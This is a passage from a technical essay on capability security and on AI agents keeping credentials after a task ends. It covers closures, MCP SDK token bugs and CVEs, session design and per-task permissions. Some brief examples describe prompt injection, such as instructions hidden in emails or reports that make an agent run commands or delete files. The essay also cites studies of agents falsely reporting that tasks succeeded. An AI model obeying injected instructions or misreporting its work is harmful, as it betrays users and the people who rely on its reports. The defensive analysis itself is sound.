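For years, many security researchers thought that capability systems could not confine programs. This view came from a 1984 argument by Boebert, which Miller and colleagues reconstruct. Alice has a low security clearance and Bob has a high one. Alice has a capability to write to a low-security area of memory, and she stores a copy of the capability there. Bob can read that area, so he picks up the capability. He can now copy secrets into the low-security area, where Alice can read them.

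Miller and colleagues reply that the attack works only in a system where programs can send capabilities wherever they can send data. They report that nearly all capability systems separate the two, so Bob could read the area's data but couldn't take a capability from it. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, a mailing-list post named after their paper, Frantz (2015) quotes Jerry Leichter's complaint that the paper "cheats a bit" by answering objections with extensions to the capability model. The complaint seems weak here if most existing systems already separated capabilities from data.

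But the paper accepts Boebert's conclusion for systems whose capabilities are plain strings of bits. Bearer tokens are plain strings, so any channel that carries text can carry one. The confinement argument therefore applies to `publish`, which `summarise` cannot receive as text, but not to the token. If the developer's program accidentally included the token in a bug report, `summarise` would have it.

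### The model needs closures to keep their variables

`publish` lets its callers use a token that they don't have. It keeps the token in its captured environment, because the token has to persist between calls and stay out of the callers' reach. Dynamic scoping would not work here, because every caller would need its own token.

Rees uses closures as the main way to protect an entire system. Scheme 48, a version of Scheme, runs on a security kernel, the innermost part of a system, which protects its resources. Rees's kernel consists of the lambda calculus with a few additions, such as hardware access and memory cells that programs can change. A running procedure can use only the objects it received when it was created and the arguments of the current call. A procedure and its caller cannot read each other's variables.

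Because the closure retains `token`, it is still usable at 10:30, but it is also hidden from the language model at 10:03. A programming language designer who tried to prevent leftover access by making closures discard their variables would also remove this protection.

### No rule for the end of access

Miller's four rules cover every way a program can gain a reference, but not how it can lose one. A program can itself drop a reference by assigning something else to the variable that held it. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that nobody else can take a capability away from a program that holds it, not even whoever created the resource. In Miller's words, passing someone a reference gives them "unconditional, full, and perpetual" access.

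The earliest design, Dennis and Van Horn's, gives owners more control. Each capability shows whether its holder is an owner, and a computation that owns a stretch of memory can delete it or deny other computations access to it. Rees's kernel follows the retention policy and leaves deletion to the system, so a program cannot end other programs' access to an object by deleting it.

Even a brief introduction can therefore have lasting effects. Suppose the main program passes `publish` to the helper `retry` to repeat a failed upload, and the call takes two seconds. If `retry` puts `publish` in a list of its own, it can keep calling it after the task ends, even if `publish` is deleted from the `tools` dictionary. Rees warns that an untrusted program might save a privilege in a memory cell "for later unexpected use". In Rees's example, Bart writes a sorting procedure that secretly saves every list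 it receives, and Lisa wants to use it to sort credit card numbers. Rees's simplest remedy is for Ned, whom they both trust, to refuse any program in which a procedure changes a memory cell, but this would also reject many harmless programs.

No reference changes when the release task ends at 10:04. The confinement argument still holds at 10:30, so only code that has received `publish`, directly or through something else, can use it to publish. That code includes the agent's program. Its leftover access breaks none of the model's rules, because none of those rules involves tasks. Despite a common claim that capabilities can't be revoked, programmers can make access revocable by handing over an intermediary that they can switch off, but someone still has to decide when to do it.

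### Proposals for agents

Some developers now want to apply the model to AI agents. Endo, an open-source project that runs JavaScript programs under object-capability rules, has a demonstration called Familiar for agents. Under those rules, an agent can use only the objects someone has passed to it.

*Security Like It's 1977* (2026), by the software security company Semgrep, proposes an addition to A2A, a protocol that agents use to communicate with each other. Semgrep objects to the way MCP clients accumulate tools. A client that connects to servers for files, databases, email and shell commands makes all of their tools available to the model at once. An instruction hidden in an email can then trigger a shell command, even though reading email doesn't require one.

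Under the proposal, an agent would request capabilities for each task. To summarise some quarterly reports, it would ask the server for permission only to read and list files in one folder, and would give its purpose and an expiry time. The server would reply with a token that has those limits and an identifier for revoking it. The agent would include the capability's identifier in every tool call, and the server would reject any call outside the limits. If one of the reports contained an instruction to delete all files and the agent followed it, the call would fail because the agent would have no capability for deletion. An agent could also make a narrower capability for a single report and pass it to another agent.

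Semgrep claims that an attacker who took over such an agent could not write to any file, read outside the folder, use other servers' tools or continue after the expiry time. This follows from the design if servers enforce the limits, although Semgrep reports no tests. An attacker could still read every report in the folder. Clients could also keep using ambient authority during the first two of the three planned phases.

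These capabilities are tokens, so they are more like keys than object references. Semgrep doesn't specify their format, and unless the chosen format ties a token to its holder, an agent could give a copy to anyone.

Semgrep also states a principle about time that Miller's rules lack: "When the task completes, the capability dies." However, the proposal includes no message for telling the server that a task is complete. A capability set to expire at 11:00 would outlast a task that ended at 10:04, unless someone used the identifier to revoke it.

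## Does access end when the task ends? The argument step by step

At 10:30 the release task is over and the agent can still publish. The comparison with closures explains this with three premises:

1. The handler captured a credential.
2. The handler is still reachable after the task.
3. Nothing has disabled the handler or the credential.

Therefore the agent still has access.

The conclusion follows if the credential is a bearer token and the service is still running. But an agent can also have leftover access when one of the premises is false, so finding a false premise doesn't prove that the system is safe.

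### What would make each premise false

If the handler reads the token from the process environment each time it runs, it captures nothing, but the agent can still publish at 10:30 because the token is still there. Some tools require no credential. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) found that 3,233 of 7,973 live servers, about 41%, let any client call their tools without authentication. An agent can keep using those tools after any task ends.

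Keeping the credential out of the agent's program entirely is more useful. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) points out that nobody can misuse a credential that isn't in the system, however capable the agent is. For example, the agent could prepare version 2.4.0 and a person could publish it.

The handler becomes unreachable when the program deletes `publish` from the `tools` dictionary and no other reference to it remains. Ending the Python process also removes it. But the handler may already have passed its work to another program. For example, `publish` might put each upload in a queue, along with the token, for a separate worker program that keeps running and sending uploads after the Python process ends.

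*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes similar problems with scheduled jobs and with credentials that an agent has delegated. In two of its simulated test runs, cancelling the task alone did not stop an action that was already scheduled. Withdrawing the original permission also failed to stop the action in a run that had no check at the place where it would take effect. Two runs that withdrew the permission and had such a check stopped the action.

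The remaining premise is false if the token has expired, someone has revoked it, or someone has used the handler's off switch. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, tested the effect of disabling access while keeping almost everything else the same. The test used PORTICO, a program that sits between a coding agent's model and its tools. In one task, the agent has to add a timeout setting to two files but starts with access to only one. When it asks for the other, PORTICO issues a handle, an identifier that works only for that file and that period of access. Once the relevant tests pass, PORTICO cancels the handle.

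A comparison system issued the same handles at the same points but never cancelled them. It matched PORTICO's task success, but it allowed all ten attempts to reuse a handle after its period had closed, while PORTICO rejected all ten. This difference follows almost directly from the design and doesn't indicate how often agents would try to reuse old access on their own. The equal task success is more informative because it suggests that ending access promptly need not interfere with the work.

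Even disabling a credential may not stop everything it started. In *When Does Authorization End?* (2026), Santos-Grueiro paused a request to Kafka, a system that stores and passes on streams of messages, just after Kafka had checked the request's permission. Every server in the test then applied a revocation, but the request still added its message when it resumed. Likewise, if the release service approves an upload just before someone revokes the token at 10:04, the upload could still finish afterward. Revocation also can't recall information that a recipient already has, as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes.

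### Three meanings of "keeps access"

The statement that an agent "keeps access" can mean three things:

- The agent can still call the handler.
- The secret still exists somewhere.
- The service still accepts the secret.

Closures are relevant to the first two meanings, but only the service determines whether it accepts the token. The table applies these meanings to five situations in which the first task has ended but the token has not expired.

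| Situation | Can the agent call the handler? | Does the secret exist? | Does the service accept it? | Is this a security failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program dropped the handler, but a copy of the token remains | no | yes | yes | yes, if the wrong person or program can read the copy |
| The handler remains, but someone revoked the token | yes | yes | no | no, unless the handler can get a new token |
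| The handler remains and the token works, but nobody calls the handler | yes | yes | yes | yes, though it has done no harm yet |
| The handler is unreachable, but Python has not reclaimed its memory | no | yes | yes | usually not |
| The handler remains when the agent starts a second user's task | yes | yes | yes | yes, and often a serious one |

The three questions have the same answers for the copied token and the unreclaimed memory, but the verdicts differ because of who can read the secret. A whole team may be able to read a copy in a log file, while reading another program's memory usually requires special privileges on the same machine.

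Revoking the token protects the release service even if `publish` stays in the dictionary. Removing the handler still seems worthwhile, because a model may keep trying tools it can see. In a PORTICO test with four episodes, Santos-Grueiro showed the model more actions without giving it permission to carry them out. No forbidden action succeeded, but blocked attempts rose from 67 to 84.

It makes more sense to count the access itself as the failure, even if the agent never misuses the working handler. Whether the agent calls `publish` at 10:30 depends on what the model reads, and the developer doesn't control what strangers write in bug reports. How serious the failure is depends on what the token permits and for how long.

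#### A second user

The last row of the table can be a failure even if the first user's task is still running. *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal by Silverlock published by the internet company Cloudflare, describes an agent that works for both Alice and Bob. Alice may see revenue data, but Bob may not. If a handler captured Alice's token and the agent uses it to answer Bob's question, the service treats the request as valid and Bob gets data he has no permission to see.

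Deleting the shared handler when Alice's task ends could stop work that Bob may have separate permission for. Zhu and Wang would let such work continue only if the system explicitly switches it to a permission that doesn't depend on Alice's. Giving each user a separate handler would keep their tokens apart, but Alice's data could still reach Bob through the model's conversation or a stored answer. Silverlock doubts that anyone can yet build complete access control for shared agents.

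### When is a task over?

One objection to the comparison is that tasks, unlike blocks of code, often have no definite end. The release task ends at a definite time, even though the program doesn't detect it, but other tasks may not. If the user replies "now update the release notes", this could be a new task or the rest of the old one.

In the Model Context Protocol, a "task" tracks one slow tool call. According to the protocol's *Tasks* extension, the status "completed" includes calls whose result reports an error, so a failed upload of version 2.4.0 could count as completed while the user's job is unfinished. A successful upload could also be one step in a longer job, such as publishing the release and then checking that it installs. Work may also continue after a cancellation request, because the server has to acknowledge the request but doesn't have to stop the work.

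#### Asking the model

The program could treat the task as over when the model's output indicates that it is. Many agent frameworks already use the model's output to help decide when to stop. But *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) includes a failure category, "termination miss", for agents that keep reasoning or calling tools after giving their final answer.

In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) asked models to label their progress in every message to a simulated customer, then checked each label against the state of the test environment. Three recent models, including OpenAI's gpt-6-astra, labelled 74–100% of messages correctly in the middle of a task but only 48–64% after it was complete. Every wrong label after completion named an earlier stage. A program that waited for these models to report completion before removing `publish` would often have left it in place too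 long.

Some of those errors may reflect disagreement about what completion means. The models often reported completion only after the customer seemed to confirm that the problem was solved, as a careful human assistant might, while the researchers' labels depended on the environment.

Models also report success too early. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 runs of customer-service agents, of which 1,730 failed. In 616 of the failures, about 6% of all runs, the agent claimed to have done something it hadn't. These cases made up 47% of failures in retail tasks but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result. Asking another model to judge wasn't much help. No judge scored above 0.65 at detecting false claims of success, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

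If the model reports completion too early, the program removes `publish`, and the task fails or someone has to restore access. If the report comes late or never, `publish` stays available after the task ends. An attacker who can influence the model could also stop it from reporting completion. It therefore seems fairly safe to let a model give up access early, but not to rely on it as the only way to end access.

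#### Other ways to define the end

PORTICO ends access when tests it launched itself pass, when the software coordinating the work moves to another stage, or when an authenticated person intervenes. It ignores the model's own claim to have finished. This approach works well for tasks with a clear test of success. The task of publishing a release could end when the service lists version 2.4.0, but "help me with this project" has no comparable test.

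A stricter stopping rule can reduce premature endings. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) tested a system that requires evidence before an agent may finish. In 66 runs that started from incomplete work, the system never stopped without adequate support, whereas another controller did so in 40 of 66. Such a rule makes a reported ending more believable, but an agent that never produces the evidence would keep its access unless something else ended it.

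Silverlock avoids much of the ambiguity by defining an agent as a single run for one task. A new event or tomorrow's scheduled job starts a new run, and each credential expires by the end of its run. This suits a nightly accounting job better than an open-ended conversation. A fixed expiry time has the same difficulty. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) observes that a token can outlast its task or expire in the middle of it. If the program asks people to renew their approval too often, they tire of the requests and give broad approvals that the program remembers.

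Another approach is to check whether a call belongs to the task, rather than whether the task is over. Under the scheme in *Beyond OAuth* (2026), the user's written request determines which operations the agent may perform, and no permission should remain once those operations are done. A request to publish version 2.4.0 would not permit the agent to publish 2.4.1, whether at 10:03 or 10:30.

However, the system still has to determine which operations have happened. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes an agent that has permission to buy one item and whose purchase request times out. The purchase may still have gone through, and if it did, retrying would buy a second item.

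The three-premise argument still holds despite the objection, because it begins after the task has ended, by whatever definition the user has in mind. But someone who wants to prevent leftover access needs a definition, and the theory of closures doesn't provide one.

### Keeping a variable on purpose

Another objection is that closures keep their variables by design, whereas leftover access is a mistake, so comparing the two might wrongly suggest that closures are faulty.

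But the intended release depends on `publish` keeping its token, so the language isn't at fault. The function is the same at 10:30 as at 10:03, but the user's reason for giving it the token no longer applies.

A user may also want an agent to keep its access after finishing one piece of work, for example to publish a test version every night. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the July 2026 version of MCP explains how clients can request refresh tokens, partly because agents' tasks can last a long time. These tokens let clients obtain new access tokens without asking the user again. A developer who searches a program for stored credentials will find both wanted and unwanted access, and can't tell them apart without knowing what each credential is for.

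### Credentials that nobody gave for a task

The argument also assumes that the agent received a credential for a particular task, which isn't true in many deployments. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) reports that most MCP servers get their credentials from command-line arguments or environment variables, often set in the host application's configuration files. Astrix's *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, a security company's study of more than 5,000 open-source servers, found that 53% relied on long-lived keys or personal tokens and that 79% of API keys were passed through environment variables.

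These credentials are standing permissions, which may be much broader than any single task requires. They were available before the task began, and their owners expected them to remain available afterwards, so "escape" is the wrong word for them. Strictly speaking, they aren't leftover access either, because nobody granted them for one task.

We can test whether a closure is the reason access lasts by imagining the handler rewritten to capture nothing. Suppose `publish` captures a year-long key that the server loaded from its configuration at startup. If the developer changes it to load the key on every call, the agent can still publish at 10:30. The closure was one place where the key was stored, but it wasn't the reason the access lasted. In the original release example, the closure is the reason if the program receives the token once and stores it nowhere else, because a `publish` function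 that did not keep the token would need a new one from its caller.

Saltzer and Schroeder recommended in 1975 that programs and users have only the permissions they need. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* argues that organisations settled for permissions based on people's roles because changing them for every task was impractical. An agent's task arrives as text, so software could choose suitable permissions each time. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends limiting access to the task's duration in high-stakes areas such as healthcare. If more developers issue credentials this way, the comparison could apply to more agents, because more handlers will hold credentials that they ought to lose when a task ends.

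### What the code can settle

Suppose two companies run the same eight-line release program. A release manager at the first revokes the token at 10:04, while the second company's token lasts a year. In both programs, the `publish` function captures the same variable and remains in the same dictionary, but at 10:30 only the second company's agent can publish.

A reviewer can see from the code that `publish` keeps the token and that the program never removes the function. The comparison with closures answers that part of the question well. To tell whether the agent has leftover access, the reviewer also needs to know what the user meant by the task, whether the service still accepts the token, and whether another program has a copy.

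## Captured tokens in tool servers, and passing them with each call

A reviewer can find the token that `publish` keeps by looking at the function's free variables. That check would have missed a fault in the official Python software development kit (SDK) for writing MCP servers and clients. Handlers in some servers kept getting an old token, although no function had captured it in a closure.

The SDK developer maxisbey reported the fault in March 2026 in GitHub issue 2208, *get_access_token() returns stale token in stateful streamable-HTTP sessions*. A handler calls `get_access_token()` to get the token that came with the current request. But in a stateful session, where the server keeps information about a client between requests, the function returned the token from the request that had opened the session. It kept returning that token until the session ended, even if the client later sent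 a different one.

In the issue's test, a server offers one tool, `whoami`, whose handler calls `get_access_token()` and returns the result. The client opens a session with "token-A", calls `whoami` and gets "token-A" back. It then switches to "token-B" and calls `whoami` again in the same session. The handler should have returned "token-B", but it returned "token-A".

### How the first token reached the second request

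An asynchronous Python server runs many jobs at once, switching between them whenever one has to wait for the network. (Python calls these jobs "tasks", which are unrelated to a user's task.) Many functions in a server depend on who the current user is, and passing that information to each of them is tedious. Python therefore offers context variables, which are global variables that can have a different value in each job. Each job has a table of these values, called its context. When one job starts another, the new job gets a copy of the table, and later changes to one copy don't affect the other.

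The SDK kept the current user's token in a context variable named `auth_context_var`. In the test, this happens:

1. The first request arrives with token A. The server checks the token, and the job handling the request sets `auth_context_var` to A.
2. This request opens a session, so its job starts a second job that will run for the whole session. The session job gets a copy of the context, which contains A.
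3. The session job starts another job to run the `whoami` handler. This job gets a copy too, so the handler correctly returns A.
4. The second request arrives with token B. The server checks it, and a new job sets `auth_context_var` to B in its own context.
5. The new job doesn't run the handler. It puts the message in a queue that belongs to the session.
6. The session job takes the message from the queue and starts a job for the handler, with a copy of its own context. The handler returns A.

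The queue passed on the message without the context. The SDK already had a unit test for `get_access_token()`, but its mock server ran everything in a single job, so the fault couldn't appear.

### Context snapshots and closures

Starting the session job in step 2 captured the token by saving a snapshot of every context variable. The session job is much like the packages that Lisp 1.5's `FUNCTION` operator made. Strictly speaking, the handler didn't capture the token, because `get_access_token()` refers to the global name `auth_context_var`, and Python looks up its value in the context of whichever job is running. This lookup resembles dynamic scoping.

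A snapshot is harder to review than a closure. It includes all the context variables, used or not, and the SDK creates it in code that a tool's author may never read. The handler's `__closure__` attribute wouldn't show the token either. A snapshot also copies values, so setting the variable to B in another job doesn't change it. Two Python closures that share a variable would both read B. If all requests shared one variable for the token in this way, a handler might get the token of whichever request arrived last.

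The comparison with closures still holds, because the program started a function during one request and kept running it in that request's environment after the request had ended. The premise that the handler captured a credential only needs to be widened to include credentials captured in a context as well as those captured in a variable.

The harm depends on how token B differs from token A. The server checks B before accepting the second request, so the fault doesn't admit anyone without a valid token. If B is just a newer token for the same user, the likely result is lost access, because the handler may try to use A after it has expired. But if an administrator withdrew the user's permission to publish at 10:04 and B no longer includes it, a handler that checks permissions with `get_access_token()` would get the old ones and publish anyway, which is leftover access. If B belongs to a different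 user, the handler treats that user's request as if it came from the first user.

### Fixing the stale token

The same fault had already appeared in FastMCP, a separate framework for writing MCP servers in Python. Its users noticed that handlers didn't see the new token after a client had refreshed an old one. *Fix get_access_token() returning stale token after OAuth refresh* (jlowin, 2025), pull request 2505, changed FastMCP's version of `get_access_token()` to look in the current HTTP request first and fall back on the SDK's context variable only if it finds no token there. FastMCP merged the change on 1 December 2025, three months before issue 2208.

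The change that removed the cause from the SDK came from work on tracing, which records how a request moves through several programs. Handlers were losing tracing information in the same way. *Propagate contextvars.Context through anyio streams without modifying SessionMessage* (Kludex, 2026), pull request 2298, made each message in the queue carry a snapshot of its sender's context. The SDK then starts the handler's job in that context. In the `whoami` test, the sender of the second message has token B, so the handler should get B. The SDK now captures a context once per message instead of once per session.

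Context is easy to get wrong, even for people working on it. An early version of the same change applied the saved context while Python was creating the handler's work but not while running it, and Kludex corrected this in a later commit.

The project merged the change on 31 March 2026. The pull request doesn't mention issue 2208, so it seems to have fixed the stale token as a side effect. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / modelcontextprotocol/python-sdk issues and pull requests* lists a separate proposal to fix stale authentication in stateful sessions as still open in mid-April. Kludex's change also went into the code for version 2 of the SDK. Model Context Protocol's *Releases* lists no equivalent in versions 1.27.0 to 1.27.2, so servers on those versions probably still had the fault.

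maxisbey had proposed removing `get_access_token()` altogether. Nothing in the SDK's own code or examples called it, and a handler could already read the correct token from the request object. The developers didn't adopt this. Model Context Protocol's *Migration Guide* lists the function among the parts that carry over into version 2.

### Shared objects and borrowed sessions

Two other faults in MCP's SDKs have CVE numbers, which identify publicly known security flaws. In both, something outlasts a request, but the comparison with closures fits one better than the other.

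CVE-2026-25536 affected versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 of the TypeScript SDK and could send one client's data to another. OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026) rates its severity 7.1 out of 10. GitHub's *GHSA-345P-7CG4-V4C7* (2026) attributes it to two kinds of sharing.

In one case, several clients share a transport, the object that receives requests and returns responses. The transport keeps a table of which connection is waiting for which message number. Standard clients number their messages from 0, so Alice and Bob can easily send the same number at about the same time. Bob's entry then overwrites Alice's, and Alice's result goes to Bob.

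In the other, clients have separate transports but share a server object, which has a single field for the current transport. If Bob connects while Alice's tool is running, the field changes to Bob's transport, and progress messages meant for Alice can go to Bob. The final result still reaches Alice, because the SDK captured a reference to her transport when it began handling her call.

Version 1.26.0 raises an error when a program tries to share these objects, so developers have to create new ones for each session or request. This fault isn't leftover access, since nobody's token stays usable and no task has to end. It doesn't involve an escaping closure either; capturing a reference protected Alice's result.

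According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-52869* (2026), the Python SDK matched requests to existing sessions by session identifier alone, without checking that the caller had opened the session. A user with a valid token of their own could therefore send messages in another user's session after learning its identifier. Version 1.27.2 ties each session to the user who opened it. MITRE's *CVE-2026-52869* (2026) gives that version as the first fixed one and lists no known exploitation as of 16 July 2026.

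The flaw is worse when combined with issue 2208. If Bob called a tool in Alice's session, the handler would run in the context from Alice's first request, and `get_access_token()` would return Alice's token. The `whoami` test nearly demonstrates this, because its server treats the two tokens as belonging to different clients but still accepts both in one session.

Tying a session to a user doesn't keep that user's permissions up to date. The C# SDK rejects a request if the user's identity has changed since the session began. But Model Context Protocol's *HTTP Context* warns that other details, such as roles and permissions, can become outdated during a session because the server doesn't recheck them. With an older transport, handlers also see the headers and user details from the request that opened the connection, as in issue 2208. A user who lost the right to publish at 10:04 might still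 appear to have it at 10:30.

### Giving the handler a token with each call

A handler can't use an old token if it never keeps one. The release program could make the token a parameter:

```python
def publish(token, version):
    headers = {"Authorization": "Bearer " + token}
    return post(RELEASES_URL, version, headers)
tools["publish"] = publish
```

This `publish` has no closure variables, so it can stay in the dictionary without keeping a credential. At 10:03 the program around the model runs `tools["publish"](token, "2.4.0")`. The model still chooses only the version, and the program adds the token. If the program discards the token at 10:04, it has no token to pass in a call at 10:30.

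But the program has to discard the token. If it stores the token in a variable and adds it to every call, `publish` works at 10:30 just as before. MCP clients do this, holding the token and putting it in the header of each request. The leftover access has moved from the server to the client. This still seems better, because the client is closer to the user and more likely to detect that a task is over. The server can also check each call against the user's current permissions rather than those from the start of the session.

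A handler could still save a token that it receives as an argument, like Rees's sorting procedure that secretly saves lists. Passing the token with each call only means that a non-malicious handler doesn't need to keep it.

Version 2 of the Python SDK passes information about the request with each call. According to Model Context Protocol's *What's new in v2*, every lower-level handler takes two parameters, `ctx` for the request's context and `params` for the call's details. (This `ctx` is an ordinary object, not one of Python's tables of context variables.) In version 1, a handler got the same object through a context variable. Pull request 2203, maxisbey's *refactor* (2026), removed that variable because the SDK was already passing the object to its internal functions.

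Explicit arguments also make mistakes easier to notice. If a programmer forgets a required argument, Python raises an error the first time the call runs. In issue 2208, the context variable held a plausible but wrong value, and the SDK's tests passed.

### Why nobody could say how long a session lasts

If sessions had always ended with the user's task, a token captured at the start of one would have done little damage. But MCP never defined when a session begins or ends. Alexander (2026), in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, the proposal known as SEP-2567, found that applications had made very different choices:

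| Client | When it starts a new session |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | for every tool call |
| Most desktop applications and code editors | when the application starts |
| Web applications | typically when the page loads |

A server that kept a release token in its session record would lose the token between two calls from ChatGPT. With a code editor, it would keep the token until the user quit the editor, perhaps days later, and every conversation in that window would share it. A server's author can't know which will happen. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a related danger, in which two conversations share state through one server and instructions from one influence the other.

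A session also allows only one of each resource. Alexander describes an agent that starts several subagents to shop for a single order. They should share a basket, but each needs its own web browser. In a shared session they interfere with each other's browsers, and in separate sessions they can't share the basket.

Alexander's proposal, adopted in the July 2026 version, therefore removed sessions from the protocol. The change probably affected few servers. In a random sample of 1,000 open-source MCP servers, classified by a language model, 90% never referred to a session identifier in their own code, 2.5% stored application data by session, and 0.5% tied authentication data to a session.

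The new TypeScript SDK goes further than the protocol requires. In Vaswani's *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28* (2026), the migrated server creates a new server object for every request, which GitHub had recommended as a workaround for CVE-2026-25536.

Sessions are still in use, however. Version 2 of the Python SDK also serves clients that use the 2025 protocol, and those clients still open sessions. According to the SDK's documentation, most clients today use that protocol. In September 2026, version 2.2.0 added a time limit for idle sessions and a cap on their number, according to Releasebot's *MCP Python SDK Updates & Release Notes* (2026). An idle limit would also remove any context saved in a forgotten session.

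### Handles that outlive connections

Servers without sessions still need to keep state between calls. Alexander recommends explicit handles, which are strings that identify something stored on the server. Suppose the release server has a tool `start_release`, which takes a version and returns the handle "rel_7f3k9". The model then passes that handle as an argument to `publish`. The protocol treats the handle as an ordinary string and doesn't require servers to follow Alexander's advice about it.

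Handles outlive connections by design. They appear in the results of tool calls, so a saved conversation contains them. If the user reopens the conversation on another device, the model can continue with the same release. An agent can also pass a handle to a subagent, which solves the problem with the basket and the browsers. The end of a connection is a poor reason to delete any of this, because the user might only have reloaded a page.

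Without sessions, servers have no signal to clean up. Alexander argues that sessions never gave a reliable one, because some clients ended them after every call and others didn't end them at all. Servers already depended on time limits. Alexander suggests stating the limit in the tool's description, for example that a basket expires after 24 hours without use, so that the model can take it into account.

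Because handles appear in conversations, they also end up in chat logs and in the prompts of other agents. Alexander's rule is that having a handle doesn't authorize someone to use it. A server with authentication should check the handle and the caller's identity together on every call. If Bob finds "rel_7f3k9" in Alice's log and tries to publish with it, the server should refuse, because Bob's token gives no access to Alice's release. Similarly, knowing a Google document's identifier doesn't give someone access to the document. The rule doesn't conflict with the object-capability model, because a handle is text and not an unforgeable reference.

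Servers without authentication can't follow Alexander's rule, because they have no caller's identity to check. The measurement study of remote servers found that such servers are common. Their handles are effectively bearer tokens, so Alexander recommends generating them with at least 128 bits of randomness, so that nobody can guess one, and limiting their lifetime. The Agentic AI Foundation also warns that a handle without proper limits could become "a magic token with unlimited power".

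The rule protects Alice's release from Bob, but not from Alice's own agent after the task is done. At 10:30 the handle is still in the agent's conversation and the client still sends Alice's token, so both checks succeed. Even if the server cancelled the handle as soon as version 2.4.0 was out, the model could call `start_release` again with version 2.4.1 and get a new one. Alexander recommends clear error messages for expired handles so that models will request new ones. Cancelling a handle therefore ends the agent's access only if getting another one requires new permission.

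### Tool calls that continue after the request

Passing a token with each request assumes the work finishes during the request. Some tool calls take too long for that. FastMCP lets a developer mark a tool as a background tool, so that the server accepts the call and a separate worker runs the handler later.

In early 2026, `get_access_token()` always returned nothing in these handlers. cristiangreco94 (2026) explains in FastMCP pull request 3121, *fix get_access_token and lifespan_context returning None in background tasks*, that neither the HTTP request nor the SDK's context variable reached the worker. This is the reverse of issue 2208, and closer to a language that discards a function's variables as soon as the function returns. The handler should keep its access in this case because the user's task continues after the request ends.

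A closure or a context can't easily move to a worker in another process. cristiangreco94 proposed that when the server accepts the call, it save the token in Redis, a database that several programs can share. The worker would put the token back into a context variable before running the handler. If the token had expired by then, `get_access_token()` would return nothing.

Suppose the agent asks for a background release at 10:03 and the worker is busy.

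| What happens | What the handler gets |
|---|---|
| The worker starts at 10:20 | the token, which still works |
| The worker starts at 11:10 | nothing, because the token expired at 11:00 |
| Someone revokes the token at 10:10, and the worker starts at 10:20 | the token, which the release service should reject |

In the last case, the worker compares the current time with the expiry time saved with the token, so it can't detect the revocation. If the user cancelled the release without revoking the token, the worker could still publish the release, as with the scheduled actions that Zhu and Wang tested. The database is also another place from which someone could steal the token.

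Giving the worker a longer-lasting token would help when it starts late but make the other problems worse. It may be safer to save a record of who asked for what, and have the worker request a narrow credential when it starts. This works only if the authorization service will issue that credential while the user is away.

It isn't clear from the discussion exactly what FastMCP adopted. Another contributor, gfortaine, reported adding the saved token to pull request 2906, along with other changes to background tools. A maintainer replied that 2906 had just been merged, but also asked cristiangreco94 to update 3121 for review, which suggests the merged version might not have included the token. cristiangreco94 instead closed 3121 unmerged, believing gfortaine's work had replaced it.

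### State that every request shares

A server also needs some things before any request arrives, such as a pool of database connections. In the Python SDK, the developer creates these in a function called the lifespan. In version 1, this function ran once per session, or once per request in stateless mode. In version 2, an HTTP server runs it once, at startup, and all sessions and requests share what it creates.

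This makes connection pools use far fewer resources, but it can change who shares a credential. A version 1 server might have used the lifespan to create a separate connection to the release service for each session. After the upgrade, the same code would create one connection for all sessions, and Python wouldn't report an error because the code is still valid. According to the SDK's documentation, developers should move anything specific to one connection into the handler.

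Sharing a credential isn't always a mistake. A release server may well have a single account with the release service. Whether the server loads that account's key at startup or reads it from the process environment, the release service can't distinguish Alice's requests from Bob's, so the server has to decide for each call whether the caller may publish. Passing Alice's token to the handler adds no security if the handler ignores it and uses the shared key.

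The online-shopping software company commercetools had a fault of this kind in its MCP server. According to commercetools (2026), a server that started with its own credentials silently ignored the tokens in callers' requests, so a caller with narrow permissions could have used the server's broader ones. The request handler also modified a configuration object that all requests shared, so two simultaneous requests might have interfered with each other. The new version builds a separate configuration for each request from the caller's token, no longer uses the startup credentials for network requests, and rejects any request without a token.

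## Checking before code runs that a permission cannot escape

Even when the token is passed with each call, a function that receives it could still save it. Some compilers can check for this kind of escape before a program runs, and reject the program if a function could carry a value out of the scope meant to contain it.

Rust, a language that manages memory without the automatic clean-up Python uses, has a well-known check of this kind. In Rust, part of the release program might look like this:

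```rust
fn start_task(token: String) -> Box<dyn Fn(&str)> {
    Box::new(|version| post(version, &token))
}
```

As in the Python version, `start_task` returns a function that sends a version with the token. By default, a Rust closure like this one borrows the variables it uses, meaning it holds a pointer to memory that other code owns. `start_task` owns `token`, which disappears when `start_task` returns, so the compiler rejects the program with the error "closure may outlive the current function". This is the upward funarg from the stack example, but here the compiler catches it before the code runs.

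The compiler rejects any code it can't prove safe. Rust's documentation page *Error code E0373* describes a function that starts a thread and waits for it to finish. The function's variables would still exist for as long as the thread needed them, but the compiler can't prove that, so it reports E0373 anyway.

The usual fix is to write `move` before the closure. Rust then moves the token into the closure, and the program compiles. But `start_task` now returns a function that owns a working token and can publish at 10:30. Rust accepts this because the check is for memory errors, and the program no longer has one.

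Rust prevents escape better if the program lends an object and keeps ownership of it. In an example from Scala's *Scoped Capabilities*, a Rust function opens a file and passes a reference to other code, which can't store the reference in an outside variable. Adding `move` wouldn't get around this, because the borrowing code has only the reference to move. According to the same page, Rust tracks whether memory is still valid, while Scala's check tracks which permissions code can use.

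### Capture sets

In a language such as Scala, the compiler works out the type of every expression before the program runs. A type normally describes the kind of value the expression produces, such as a number or a function from text to numbers. Lhoták and four colleagues (2022) point out that types usually omit a value's free variables, even though knowing them would be enough to guarantee many safety properties. They designed a small formal language whose types include these variables. Scala 3's capture checking, an optional compiler feature, builds on that work.

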